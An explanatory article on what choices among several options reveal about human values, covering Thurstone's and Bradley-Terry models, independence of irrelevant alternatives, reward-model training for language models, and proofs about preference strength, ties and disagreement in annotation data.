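# What choices among several options reveal about human values, and where they mislead

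## What a choice among several options records

A best-of-k choice records which of k options a person picked. Psychologists collect such choices to measure attitudes, economists and market researchers to estimate what people want from a product or a public service, and AI developers to train chatbots to give answers people like. All of them treat the picks as evidence of what people value. The method is appealing partly because picking is easy. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert points out that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

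*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how chatbot users' tastes differ. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith (A), others a secular one along the lines of "healing takes time" (B). Suppose a woman is offered these two replies, along with one that suggests a support group (C) and one that asks what happened (D). She reads the whole menu (the set of options offered in one question) and picks A.

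The record shows only that she took A when offered A, B, C and D on that occasion. So she put A ahead of the other three, but we can't tell how she would order B, C and D among themselves. Nor can we tell her preference strength, meaning how much better one option is than another. She may not even think A is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers may be wrong.

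People can't show a preference for an answer they weren't offered. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone choosing between an apple and a banana can't show that they wanted a mamey. This happens often with chatbots, because the answers offered come from language models that respond in much the same way. The researchers sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 models in the usual way. On average, 15% of the sets had at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority). In the other sets, a person with those values could not have shown them by choosing.

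The record also lacks her reason for the choice unless someone asks for it. Zhang and colleagues asked for reasons in 44% of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, a dataset they later built with people in five countries.

### How much each kind of answer settles

A pairwise comparison is a best-of-k choice with k equal to 2. In a full ranking, the person puts all k options in order. In a best-worst choice, a format Jordan Louviere devised in 1987, the person picks only the top option and the bottom one. A rating is a score for one option on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A forced choice is any question that people must answer by picking an option, with no tie, abstention or "neither" allowed.

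Four options make six pairs. The woman's pick of A settles three of them (A over B, A over C, A over D). If she also names D as the worst, that adds B over D and C over D, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. A full ranking would include that as well.

| Format, with four options | Pairs settled, of 6 | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 1 | 1 bit |
| Best of four | 3 | 2 bits |
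| Best and worst | 5 | 3.6 bits |
| Full ranking | 6 | 4.6 bits |
| Four ratings from 1 to 7 | up to 6 (equal ratings leave a pair open) | 11.2 bits |

With k options, one pick records k − 1 pairwise preferences, a best-worst choice records 2k − 3, and a full ranking records all k(k − 1)/2. One pick therefore covers 2/k of the pairs, which is half with four options and a fifth with ten. Most of these pairwise preferences are inferred, though, since the woman was never shown A and D alone, for example.

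The last column counts possible answers instead of pairs. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely, and a pick among k equally likely options carries log2 k bits. A pick carries less on average when some options are more likely than others. In a survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues put the standard answer of Meta's model Llama 3.3 on every menu beside three answers chosen to express different values. Americans picked the standard answer 61% of the time, so their average pick carried at most about 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four answers had been equally likely.

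Counting bits also reveals double counting. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models on menus of four, one of their methods turned each menu into three pairs, the winner against each loser. Three separate pairwise questions could have yielded three bits, but a single pick from four options yields at most two. Because all three pairs come from the same pick, one careless click can put an error into each of them.

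Ratings can in principle record much more than choices, and only ratings can show that all four answers are poor. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI experiment, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks. The team chose to ask people for the best of four answers, so that they could compare several answers after reading the prompt once. Other developers have tried graded comparisons as a compromise. Anthropic's early work on its chatbot Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert reports that the developers then reduced the grades to wins and losses before training on them, which discarded the information about preference strength.

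### From picks to numbers

A single pick is not enough to estimate a utility, a number standing for how much a person values an option. A researcher needs many picks and an assumption about why they differ. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such an assumption in 1927.

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer compares the same two handwriting samples on two occasions and gives two different verdicts. On Thurstone's account, each look at a sample produces an impression of its excellence, the impression fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer reports whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone spaces the scale so that the fluctuations form a bell curve. The distance between two samples then follows from how often one beats the other:

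S1 − S2 = x · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the typical values, σ1 and σ2 are the sizes of the fluctuations, and r is the correlation between them. The share of wins is converted into standard deviations of a bell curve to give x, so 50% gives 0 and 80% gives 0.84. If the fluctuations are independent and have the same size σ, the formula simplifies to S1 − S2 = 1.41x, in units of σ. The typical value of a sample that wins 80% of the time is then 1.19 units higher than its rival's.

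Thurstone first wrote the law for one observer who judges each pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". Applying it to a group, where each person judges each pair once, requires a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe so long as the group "is not split in some curious way". That condition plausibly holds when people judge handwriting, but it is much less likely to hold when they judge answers about God and grief.

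AI developers mostly use a close relative, the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each option has a positive worth w, and the chance of picking A over B is A's share of the combined worth:

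P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Write s for the logarithm of w and the same formula becomes a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 tastings (80%). The worths that best fit all the results are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for variants 1 to 4. With these worths, the model gives variant 2 an 83% chance of beating variant 1, calculated as 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108). This is slightly above the observed share because the same worths also have to fit the other pairs. Variant 2's score is 1.57 higher than variant 1's. The model also gives variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4, although no taster compared them.

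That last prediction comes from the assumption that one number per option is enough. Bradley's check found no sign that the model fit poorly in this test. In Bradley's experience, when the model did fail, it was often because one product had a characteristic that the others lacked. A single religious answer among secular ones seems to be such an option.

The extension to k options is short. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that an option's chance of being the pick is its share of the worth of everything on the menu:

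P(A from menu M) = w(A) / (sum of w over all options in M)

This is the logit model. When all four variants are offered, it predicts that 52% of picks will go to variant 2. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same approach to full rankings, treating a ranking as a pick from four, then a pick from the remaining three, and so on. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) mentions it as an alternative to Bradley-Terry.

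Luce's formula has a consequence that carries a lot of weight in everything built on it. Divide the chance of A by the chance of B and the sum over the menu cancels:

P(A from M) / P(B from M) = w(A) / w(B), for every menu M that contains both

This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it means that the odds of picking A over B do not depend on the other options. In the taste test, the odds of picking variant 2 over variant 1 should be 4.8 to 1 whether or not variants 3 and 4 are on offer. IIA also lets us treat a pick from four options as three ordinary Bradley-Terry pairwise wins. But it is an assumption about how people choose, and it may not hold for real choices. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce already expected problems with complex choices, because people narrow those down in stages and the result probably depends on how they group the options.

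Thurstone's model and the logit model are both random utility models, in which people pick the option with the highest utility and utilities vary by person or occasion. An option's utility is the sum of a steady part and a random part. In Thurstone's model, the random part follows a bell curve. If it instead follows an extreme-value distribution (a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the high side), independently for each option, the result is exactly the logit model. The two models usually fit pairwise data about equally well.

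It is harder to tell what the random part represents. It might be one person's changing mood or a lasting disagreement between people, and the pooled choices can look the same. In another of Bradley's examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. Diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons with the first judge and seven of ten with the second. With both judges pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, a spread that chance could easily produce. A separate test clearly detects the disagreement, but only because Bradley knew which judge made each choice.

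The scores have no natural zero, either. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a high score shows only that an option beats the others, not that it is good. (Questionnaires built on forced choices can run into a similar problem with ipsative scores, which show a trait's standing only relative to the same person's other traits.) The unit of the scale is the size of the fluctuations in judgment. Thurstone's companion paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* works out a case with three specimens in which B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although one gap is only two-thirds the size of the other, because judgments of some specimens fluctuate more. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described the unit as "frankly subjective" and defended it because the method still allows checks of internal consistency. For instance, the distance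 from A to C should equal the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

### How a reward model uses the picks

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to give AI outputs a numerical score. It is fitted as a logit model, with a neural network in place of the list of worths. Ziegler and colleagues took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, added a final layer that produces a single number r for each answer to a prompt, and adjusted the network to make the human picks as probable as possible. They did this by minimising the average of −log[exp(r(chosen)) / (sum of exp(r) over the four answers)]. With two answers this becomes log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which *RewardBench* (2024), a test suite for reward models, gives as the usual training loss. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.19 when the chosen answer scores 1.57 higher, and 1.76 when it scores 1.57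 lower. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. About 5,000 best-of-four picks were enough to change the style of GPT-2's story continuations so that people preferred them to the original model's 86% of the time. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

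Thurstone wanted each pair judged many times so that he could work with the proportion of judgments favoring each option. Reward models are usually trained without such proportions. In the two older public datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, a single annotator (a person employed to judge AI outputs) answered each prompt. Data like this don't show what share of people would pick A on the grief menu, so the network has to estimate it from picks on other prompts. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on 2,582 of its prompts, partly to provide this missing information.

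### Judgment, preference and value

The woman's pick of the faith-based answer, A, might be evidence of a momentary judgment that A was the best of the four. Unless her hand slipped, the pick is very good evidence of that judgment, which is all that Thurstone's model for a single observer requires.

Her pick might also be evidence of a stable preference, meaning that she would pick A again next week, with the answers in another order, and on a day when she is actually grieving. One pick is much weaker evidence of this. The participants in the 15,000-person survey judged answers to prompts that were not their own, and Zhang and colleagues concede that people might apply other criteria to their own questions. Picks between close options are also noisy. When the GPT-2 researchers answered their own four-way questions, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for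 random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on 46% of the summaries and 38% of the sentiment questions. These figures compare different people, so they don't measure how often one person would repeat a pick, but they suggest that many of the questions had no obvious best answer.

Or the pick might reflect a value she would endorse on reflection, that chatbots should speak to the bereaved in the language of faith. But she could also find A comforting and still believe that a machine should not offer it. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, traces the distinction to the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone picking from a menu has no obvious way to express those second-order preferences.

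What a choice records depends more on the instructions than on the format. Community Alignment told its annotators to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Zhang and colleagues write that "preference" data often comes from annotators who apply an external rubric instead. Those choices are evidence of how annotators interpret the rubric, and may reflect little of their own values.

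Ziegler and colleagues encountered the gap between judgment and value when they trained models to summarise news articles and online posts. After 60,000 human labels, the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries, but not to a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labelers seem to have looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The labelers' choices were presumably sincere, and the reward model learned from them as intended. But the researchers warned that success with the same labelers does not show that their evaluations "capture what we really care about".

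## Proofs about what forced choices leave undetermined

Researchers have proved that forced choices, in the form AI developers usually collect them, don't identify how strong people's preferences are or what it means when people disagree. In other words, even an unlimited number of these choices wouldn't determine either one uniquely.

### Order without strength

Suppose the woman who chose among four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" never makes an error, so that she always picks the reply with the highest utility. Her utilities for A, B, C and D might be 4, 3, 2 and 1. They might also be 100, 3, 2 and 1, in which case getting A matters enormously to her, or 4, 3.9, 3.8 and −50, in which case she mainly wants to avoid D. All these lists put the replies in the same order, so she would make the same pick from every possible menu. More generally, for any strictly increasing function f:

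u(A) > u(B) exactly when f(u(A)) > f(u(B))

Whatever maximizes u therefore also maximizes f(u). Unlimited error-free choices identify the order of her utilities and nothing else about them.

The Bradley-Terry model still produces scores with definite gaps, which it derives from choice frequencies and so from people's inconsistency. A reply that wins 80% of its comparisons with a rival scores 1.39 points higher, and one that wins 99% scores 4.6 points higher. If a reply wins every time, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. Under this model, a perfectly consistent person would seem to hold all her preferences, trivial or important, with unlimited strength.

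Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which choice frequencies mislead. One pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns about the same strength to the spelling fix and the medical correction. The frequencies measure how reliably people recognize the better answer, not how much they care about getting it.

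Most datasets lack these frequencies anyway. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a partial remedy on a dataset with four annotations per pair, treating agreement among annotators as a sign of preference strength. Its reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Using response time as the sign instead did not help. But agreement is itself a frequency, so four annotators would presumably be as unanimous about the spelling as about the medicine.

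### Why more comparisons don't help

Whitfill and Slocum prove a theorem about a developer who has to choose one language model from a set of feasible ones and has consistent preferences over whole models. The data are any number of records, each giving a prompt, two answers to it and the answer the developer prefers. According to the theorem, no algorithm using only such records can pick the developer's favorite model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

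The proof needs only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two hypothetical developers, Ana and Ben, agree about which answer is better on each prompt. Ana cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1 overall, while Ben cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Their records are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they like less. More records wouldn't help, because Ana's and Ben's would still match.

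In the researchers' example, a model that corrects a medical error gains 100 units of utility on one prompt, and its rival gains 0.2 on each of two others. The rival wins two of the three prompts but is far worse overall. Training seems to make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

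A companion result pins down what is missing. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, the developer's utility for a model is a sum of values r(x, y), one for each prompt x and answer y, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. Two sets of values represent the same preferences over models only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is positive. The constant b can differ from prompt to prompt without doing any harm, since every model has to answer every prompt. But a must be the same for all prompts. Comparisons within single prompts can't supply this common scale, since Ana could multiply all her values for medical prompts by 50 without changing any of her answers.

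The theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle that alignment "needs cardinal human feedback", meaning feedback with numerical strengths. It covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A forced choice across prompts, such as "Would you rather have the medical correction or the better poem?", would distinguish Ana from Ben. Choices between lotteries across prompts, such as a guaranteed better poem or a 1% chance of the medical correction, could in principle also determine the relative strengths of their preferences. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices for future work.

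The theorem also assumes that the records contain no errors. If people made fewer errors as the stakes rose, at exactly the rate the Bradley-Terry model requires, choice frequencies would reveal that Ana cares more about medicine. The spelling example is the main reason to doubt that errors follow this pattern. The theorem concerns only one person's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum set aside the problem of combining different people's preferences, which would remain even if we knew how strong everyone's preferences were.

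### Putting a price on an answer

To get the missing scale, Whitfill and Slocum measured people's willingness to pay. Labelers saw two answers, put the better one on top and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, taken from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and one was a little more formal. The labelers reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone.

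The researchers then trained one language model on the payments and another on the choices alone, and used each to predict payments on held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error, so the payments aren't just noise, and Bradley-Terry scores don't reproduce them. But the test favored that model, because only it had been trained on the quantity being predicted. It would also have had a lower error if labelers had typed larger sums for longer answers out of habit.

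Another of their experiments used a better standard, the labeler's own overall preference. Labelers compared two versions of a model that differed on only three prompts, gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, and then said which version they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the version the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods favored different versions in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeler was indifferent in 12 of those, and that payments matched the labeler's preference in 32 of the remaining 36. This is evidence that payments carry information about trade-offs. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it looked promising.

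In full-scale training on the real payments, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with payments, 51.1% without). When each pair was weighted by its payment, the rates were 56.7% with payments and 52.8% without. Training on choices alone did better where the answers differed in style. This is what we would expect if payments shift what a model learns towards what labelers consider important.

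The payments measure preference strength only under several assumptions. They were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to support their view that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. Even if people exaggerated, doing so uniformly would be harmless because it would change only the common factor a. Exaggeration that varied by topic would distort the measure, for instance if people named a large sum for a medical correction because that seemed the responsible thing to say.

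Five people is also a very small sample. The five were undergraduates and freelancers, and each pair used in training has a figure from only one of them. On a small separate set, their agreement was about 67%. They earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

Money is also a questionable common scale. The proof that payments lead to the best model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many dollars they have. That is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a rich labeler can offer more than a poor one for an answer both want equally. Whitfill and Slocum handle this by dividing each labeler's figures by the standard deviation of those figures, which removes the effect of wealth along with any real difference in how much the labelers care. Some labelers didn't use money and instead valued each improvement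 relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

### What a split vote can mean

Now suppose many people choose between the faith-based reply A and the secular reply B, and they split 50/50. Everyone might be wavering, with a momentary preference as likely to favor A as B. There might be two fixed camps, one religious and one secular. Or everyone might find the replies equally good and pick one at random because they have to choose.

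Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate these possibilities with three quantities. Each person has a stable type. Asked about A and B, a person privately prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0). Let m be the person's chance of +1 minus their chance of −1, and let a be their chance of 0. Then:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m across people.
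- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across people.
- α, the share of hidden ties, is the mean of a across people.

A forced choice turns every tie (0) into a pick. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people break ties by flipping a fair coin, so ties add equally to both sides and the share picking A is (1 + μ)/2. This share identifies μ but not τ or α.

| | Everyone wavers | Two camps | Everyone is tied |
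|---|---|---|---|
| Average direction μ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden ties α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks of A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person's two picks differ | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| "No preference", when allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. For a given μ, the possible combinations are exactly those with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If 80% pick A, then μ is 0.6. Everyone might pick A with an 80% chance (τ = 0, α = 0), or 80% might always want A and 20% always want B (τ = 0.64, α = 0). Or 60% might want A and 40% might be tied, with nobody preferring B (τ = 0.24, α = 0.4). The range shrinks as the vote approaches unanimity, and at 99%, hidden ties can't exceed 2%.

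The right response depends on which explanation is true. If people waver, a developer can average over more picks. If they fall into camps, averaging may produce a compromise that suits neither camp, and the developer has reason to give different users different answers. If the options are tied for people, the developer should ask a better question or leave the matter alone. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a test based only on anonymous forced choices can't distinguish two such explanations when both predict the same vote. Whatever the sample size, the test is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

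### Asking again, and letting people decline

Asking the same person twice identifies τ. Score a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1. The product of two picks is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product)/2. Picks by two different people are independent and each averages μ, which makes their average product μ². For one person asked twice, the average product is m². Averaged over everyone, m² equals μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore:

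between-person disagreement = (1 − μ²)/2

within-person disagreement = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

between-person − within-person = τ/2

For example, if 70% of people pick A, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. If one person's two picks differ 30% of the time, the gap is 12 percentage points and τ is 0.24. If everyone always gave the same answer each time they were asked, the same 70/30 vote would give a τ of 0.84, so most of the disagreement here comes from people changing their own answers.

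Asking each person the same question twice can't distinguish wavering from ties, since both make the two picks differ equally often. Letting people abstain does distinguish them, because α is then the share who abstain. But abstention can't distinguish wavering from camps, so identifying all three quantities requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain.

These proofs rely on idealized behavior. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes τ look larger than it is. Someone who finds two replies equally good may always pick the longer one instead of flipping a coin. If everyone did this, a universal tie would look like a unanimous preference, even when the question was repeated. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair coin is the most favorable case for forced choice. They also caution that τ captures any stable difference between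 people, whether in their values or only in how they read the instructions.

The results were validated only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in the proofs. In one simulation, using forced choices alone to decide when to average, personalize or ask again worked little better than chance, while using repeats and abstention together reliably recovered the right response. The synthetic data confirm the algebra but can't show whether real annotators fit the model.

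The method may also need a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants a 95% guarantee of the right response to a single question, with τ and α each at least 0.1 away from the cutoffs between responses. Under the paper's worst-case bounds, that takes about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 ordinary picks and 1,000 answers with abstention allowed. The simulation used only 512 ordinary picks per question and at most 64 of each other kind, but even that is far more than the ten or so annotators per prompt in part of Community Alignment.

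Still, hidden ties and changeable answers are common enough to matter. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared a model's answers from before and after training and called ties in 34%, 39% and 47% of 150 comparisons. A forced choice would have recorded each tie as a win for one side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time.

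A single abstention button leaves some ambiguity because α counts ties, refusals and cases where people can't compare the answers together. An annotator might abstain when shown two excellent replies to a bereaved person, or two terrible ones. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids part of this problem by offering "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as separate answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering options such as "unsure" and not penalizing annotators for using them.

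### Training on ties

Hidden ties also distort preference strength. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out by how much, using a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + θ · w(B))

Here θ is at least 1, and larger values mean more ties. With θ = 3, equally good answers tie half the time. If A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, A wins 71% of comparisons, B wins 4% and 25% are ties. If annotators have to choose and split the ties evenly, A gets 83% of the picks, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap as 1.61 instead of 2. It estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.77.

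The order of the answers never changes, and for θ = 3 the loss never exceeds 0.51 points, so the distortion is fairly mild within one topic. It could matter more across topics. If people declare ties more readily about poems than about medicine, forced choices shrink the gaps between poems more, which adds to the problem of the missing scale that Whitfill and Slocum found.

Developers often discard comparisons in which the two answers are close. Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, then treated the top two alike and discarded the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. One practical reason is that training on near-ties as if they had a clear winner can hurt performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added near-ties to the training data for translation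 and summarization. Performance fell when they labeled one answer in each pair as the winner. When they labeled the same pairs as ties and used a model that allows for ties, performance did not fall and the language model stayed closer to its original behavior.

Discarding ties also made a translation model worse at recognizing them. After training only on clear preferences, the model tended to give one side of a tied pair a near-certain win. When one of the tie models was used to classify held-out pairs from the translation model's scores, it correctly identified only 33% of ties, compared with 72% after training that allowed for ties.

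Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that training with ties beat standard training when the data contained enough ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues got more mixed results. They counted each tie as half a win for each side and varied the share of ties while keeping the number of examples fixed. With a quarter of the examples tied, accuracy on familiar data rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for one reward model and from 93.6% to 94.7% for another. On unfamiliar data, neither model improved steadily as the share of ties grew. Training on ties alone failed, as one would expect, since a model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score.

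None of these ties came from people. Chen and colleagues built theirs from automatic scores, and the other two teams used AI models as judges. The number of ties depended heavily on the judge. On the same Anthropic dataset of over 160,000 pairs, Liu, Ge and Zhu got 847 ties from one language model and 3,553 from another. So the experiments show that training can use ties, but they don't show that ties recorded by people would bring a reward model closer to what those people value.

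Ties can also be useful when developers construct them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes pairs of answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. Picking the winner at random teaches the model that this feature doesn't predict winning, and earlier work found that adding such pairs reduced reliance on irrelevant features. Because the developer decides in advance what is irrelevant, these ties reflect the developer's judgment and provide no new evidence about annotators.

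Liu, Pan and colleagues propose a way to give graded answers a numerical meaning. Annotators would learn that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This makes the grades easy to use in training, but it changes what annotators report. The woman who picked the faith-based reply would be estimating how many other people would pick it, rather than reporting how much she preferred it. She might care about it deeply while expecting most of them to choose something else.

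## Proofs and simulations for choices among three or more options

Adding a third option, like repeating questions or allowing abstention, can reveal more than a vote between two options. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three guesses at a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people love dogs and half love cats. Everyone picks a guess that names their animal if one is offered, and nobody cares whether a guess says "cat" or "feline".

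Every pair then splits 50/50. Dog lovers and cat lovers balance out when the options are dog and cat, or dog and feline, and everyone picks at random between cat and feline. But when all three are offered, the dog lovers pick dog and the cat lovers divide evenly between cat and feline, so dog gets 1/2 of the choices and the other two get 1/4 each.

No logit model can reproduce both results. A model that fits the pairs must give all three guesses the same worth, so it predicts that each gets a third of the three-way picks. A model that fits the three-way picks must give dog twice the worth of cat, so it predicts that dog beats cat two to one as a pair.

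| Menu | Actual picks | Logit model fitted to pairs | Logit model fitted to three-way picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 67%, 33% |
| Cat, feline | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Dog, cat, feline | 50%, 25%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 25%, 25% |

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce proposed the model. Debreu's options were a Debussy quartet and the same Beethoven symphony under two conductors. The objection is better known as the red bus/blue bus problem, which Blavatskyy (2023) states with a car and a blue bus. Adding a red bus, identical except for its color, should halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's share unchanged. Under IIA, if the car and the blue bus each started with half the commuters, the car's share would drop to a third, so repainting some buses would reduce driving.

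Each person in these examples has consistent preferences that don't change. IIA fails for the group because people who like one of the similar options also tend to like the other. In experiments on context effects, IIA may also fail because a third option changes how one person compares the first two.

### What three-way picks add

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, work out what data would reveal such links between options. They use the correlated probit model, in which a person's utilities for all n options are a single draw from a multivariate bell curve:

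X ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here μ lists the average utilities, and Σ (the covariance matrix) describes how much each utility varies and which ones rise and fall together. For a pair, the model is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with the correlation between the two utilities kept in. But each pair yields only one number, and a small difference in average utility between two options whose utilities rise and fall together can produce the same vote as a large difference between two unrelated options.

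Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many versions of μ and Σ always fit the same pairwise votes. With three options, for example, four numbers remain unknown after fixing an arbitrary zero and unit for utility, but the three pairs give only three vote shares. If all the average utilities are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever Σ is, so pairwise votes carry no information about Σ.

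The pet example fits this case. Suppose the three guesses have equal averages and equal variances, the utility of dog is independent of the other two, and ρ is the correlation between cat and feline. A standard formula for bell curves then gives

P(dog from all three) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

Dog gets 33% of the three-way picks when ρ is 0, 43% when ρ is 0.8, and 50% when ρ is 1. Each pair splits 50/50 at every ρ, so only the three-way picks show that cat and feline are correlated.

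The general proof is geometric. Since only differences in utility matter, each person's utilities for three options can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the population forms an oval cloud. Three lines, one for each possible tie between two options, cut the plane into six wedges. Each wedge holds the people with one particular ranking. A subtraction gives the share of people in it:

P(A over B over C) = P(B over C) − P(B from A, B and C)

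This works because anyone who prefers B to C, yet doesn't pick B from all three, must rank A first. Once the plane is stretched so that the cloud is round, the vote on each pair fixes how far its line lies from the center, and the share of people in the wedges fixes the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine μ and Σ. With more than three options, the same method is applied to each group of three, and the pairs that the groups share are used to put them all on one scale.

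The subtraction needs pairwise votes as well as three-way picks, because a single three-option menu gives only two independent shares, which can't determine four unknowns.

Estimating μ and Σ from limited data is harder. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give a method that uses full rankings of three options at a time, and the number of rankings it needs grows roughly with the square of the total number of options. They also prove that no method can do much better, because every pair of options has to appear together often enough. Halving the frequency of the rarest ranking multiplies the sample size their guarantee requires by about 17 million. This is a worst-case bound, and ordinary data probably need far less. The guarantee also doesn't cover the pet example in its pure form, because nobody there would ever rank dog between cat and feline.

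### Tests on sushi, jokes and movies

In tests of the method, a model received a person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. In a simulation with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time. A probit model trained on pairs scored 50%, the same as guessing, and so did a logit model. When the simulated utilities had no correlations, training on pairs produced a model with false correlations.

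On real data the gains were smaller:

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from three-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, with every person ranking every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens, most-rated movies | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix, most-rated movies | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Three-way choices clearly improved the probit model, but mostly just brought it level with the much simpler logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average effects, meaning that some movies and dishes are more popular than others. The researchers derived the choices from existing rankings and ratings rather than having people pick from menus of three, so the tests can't show how people behave when offered a third option.

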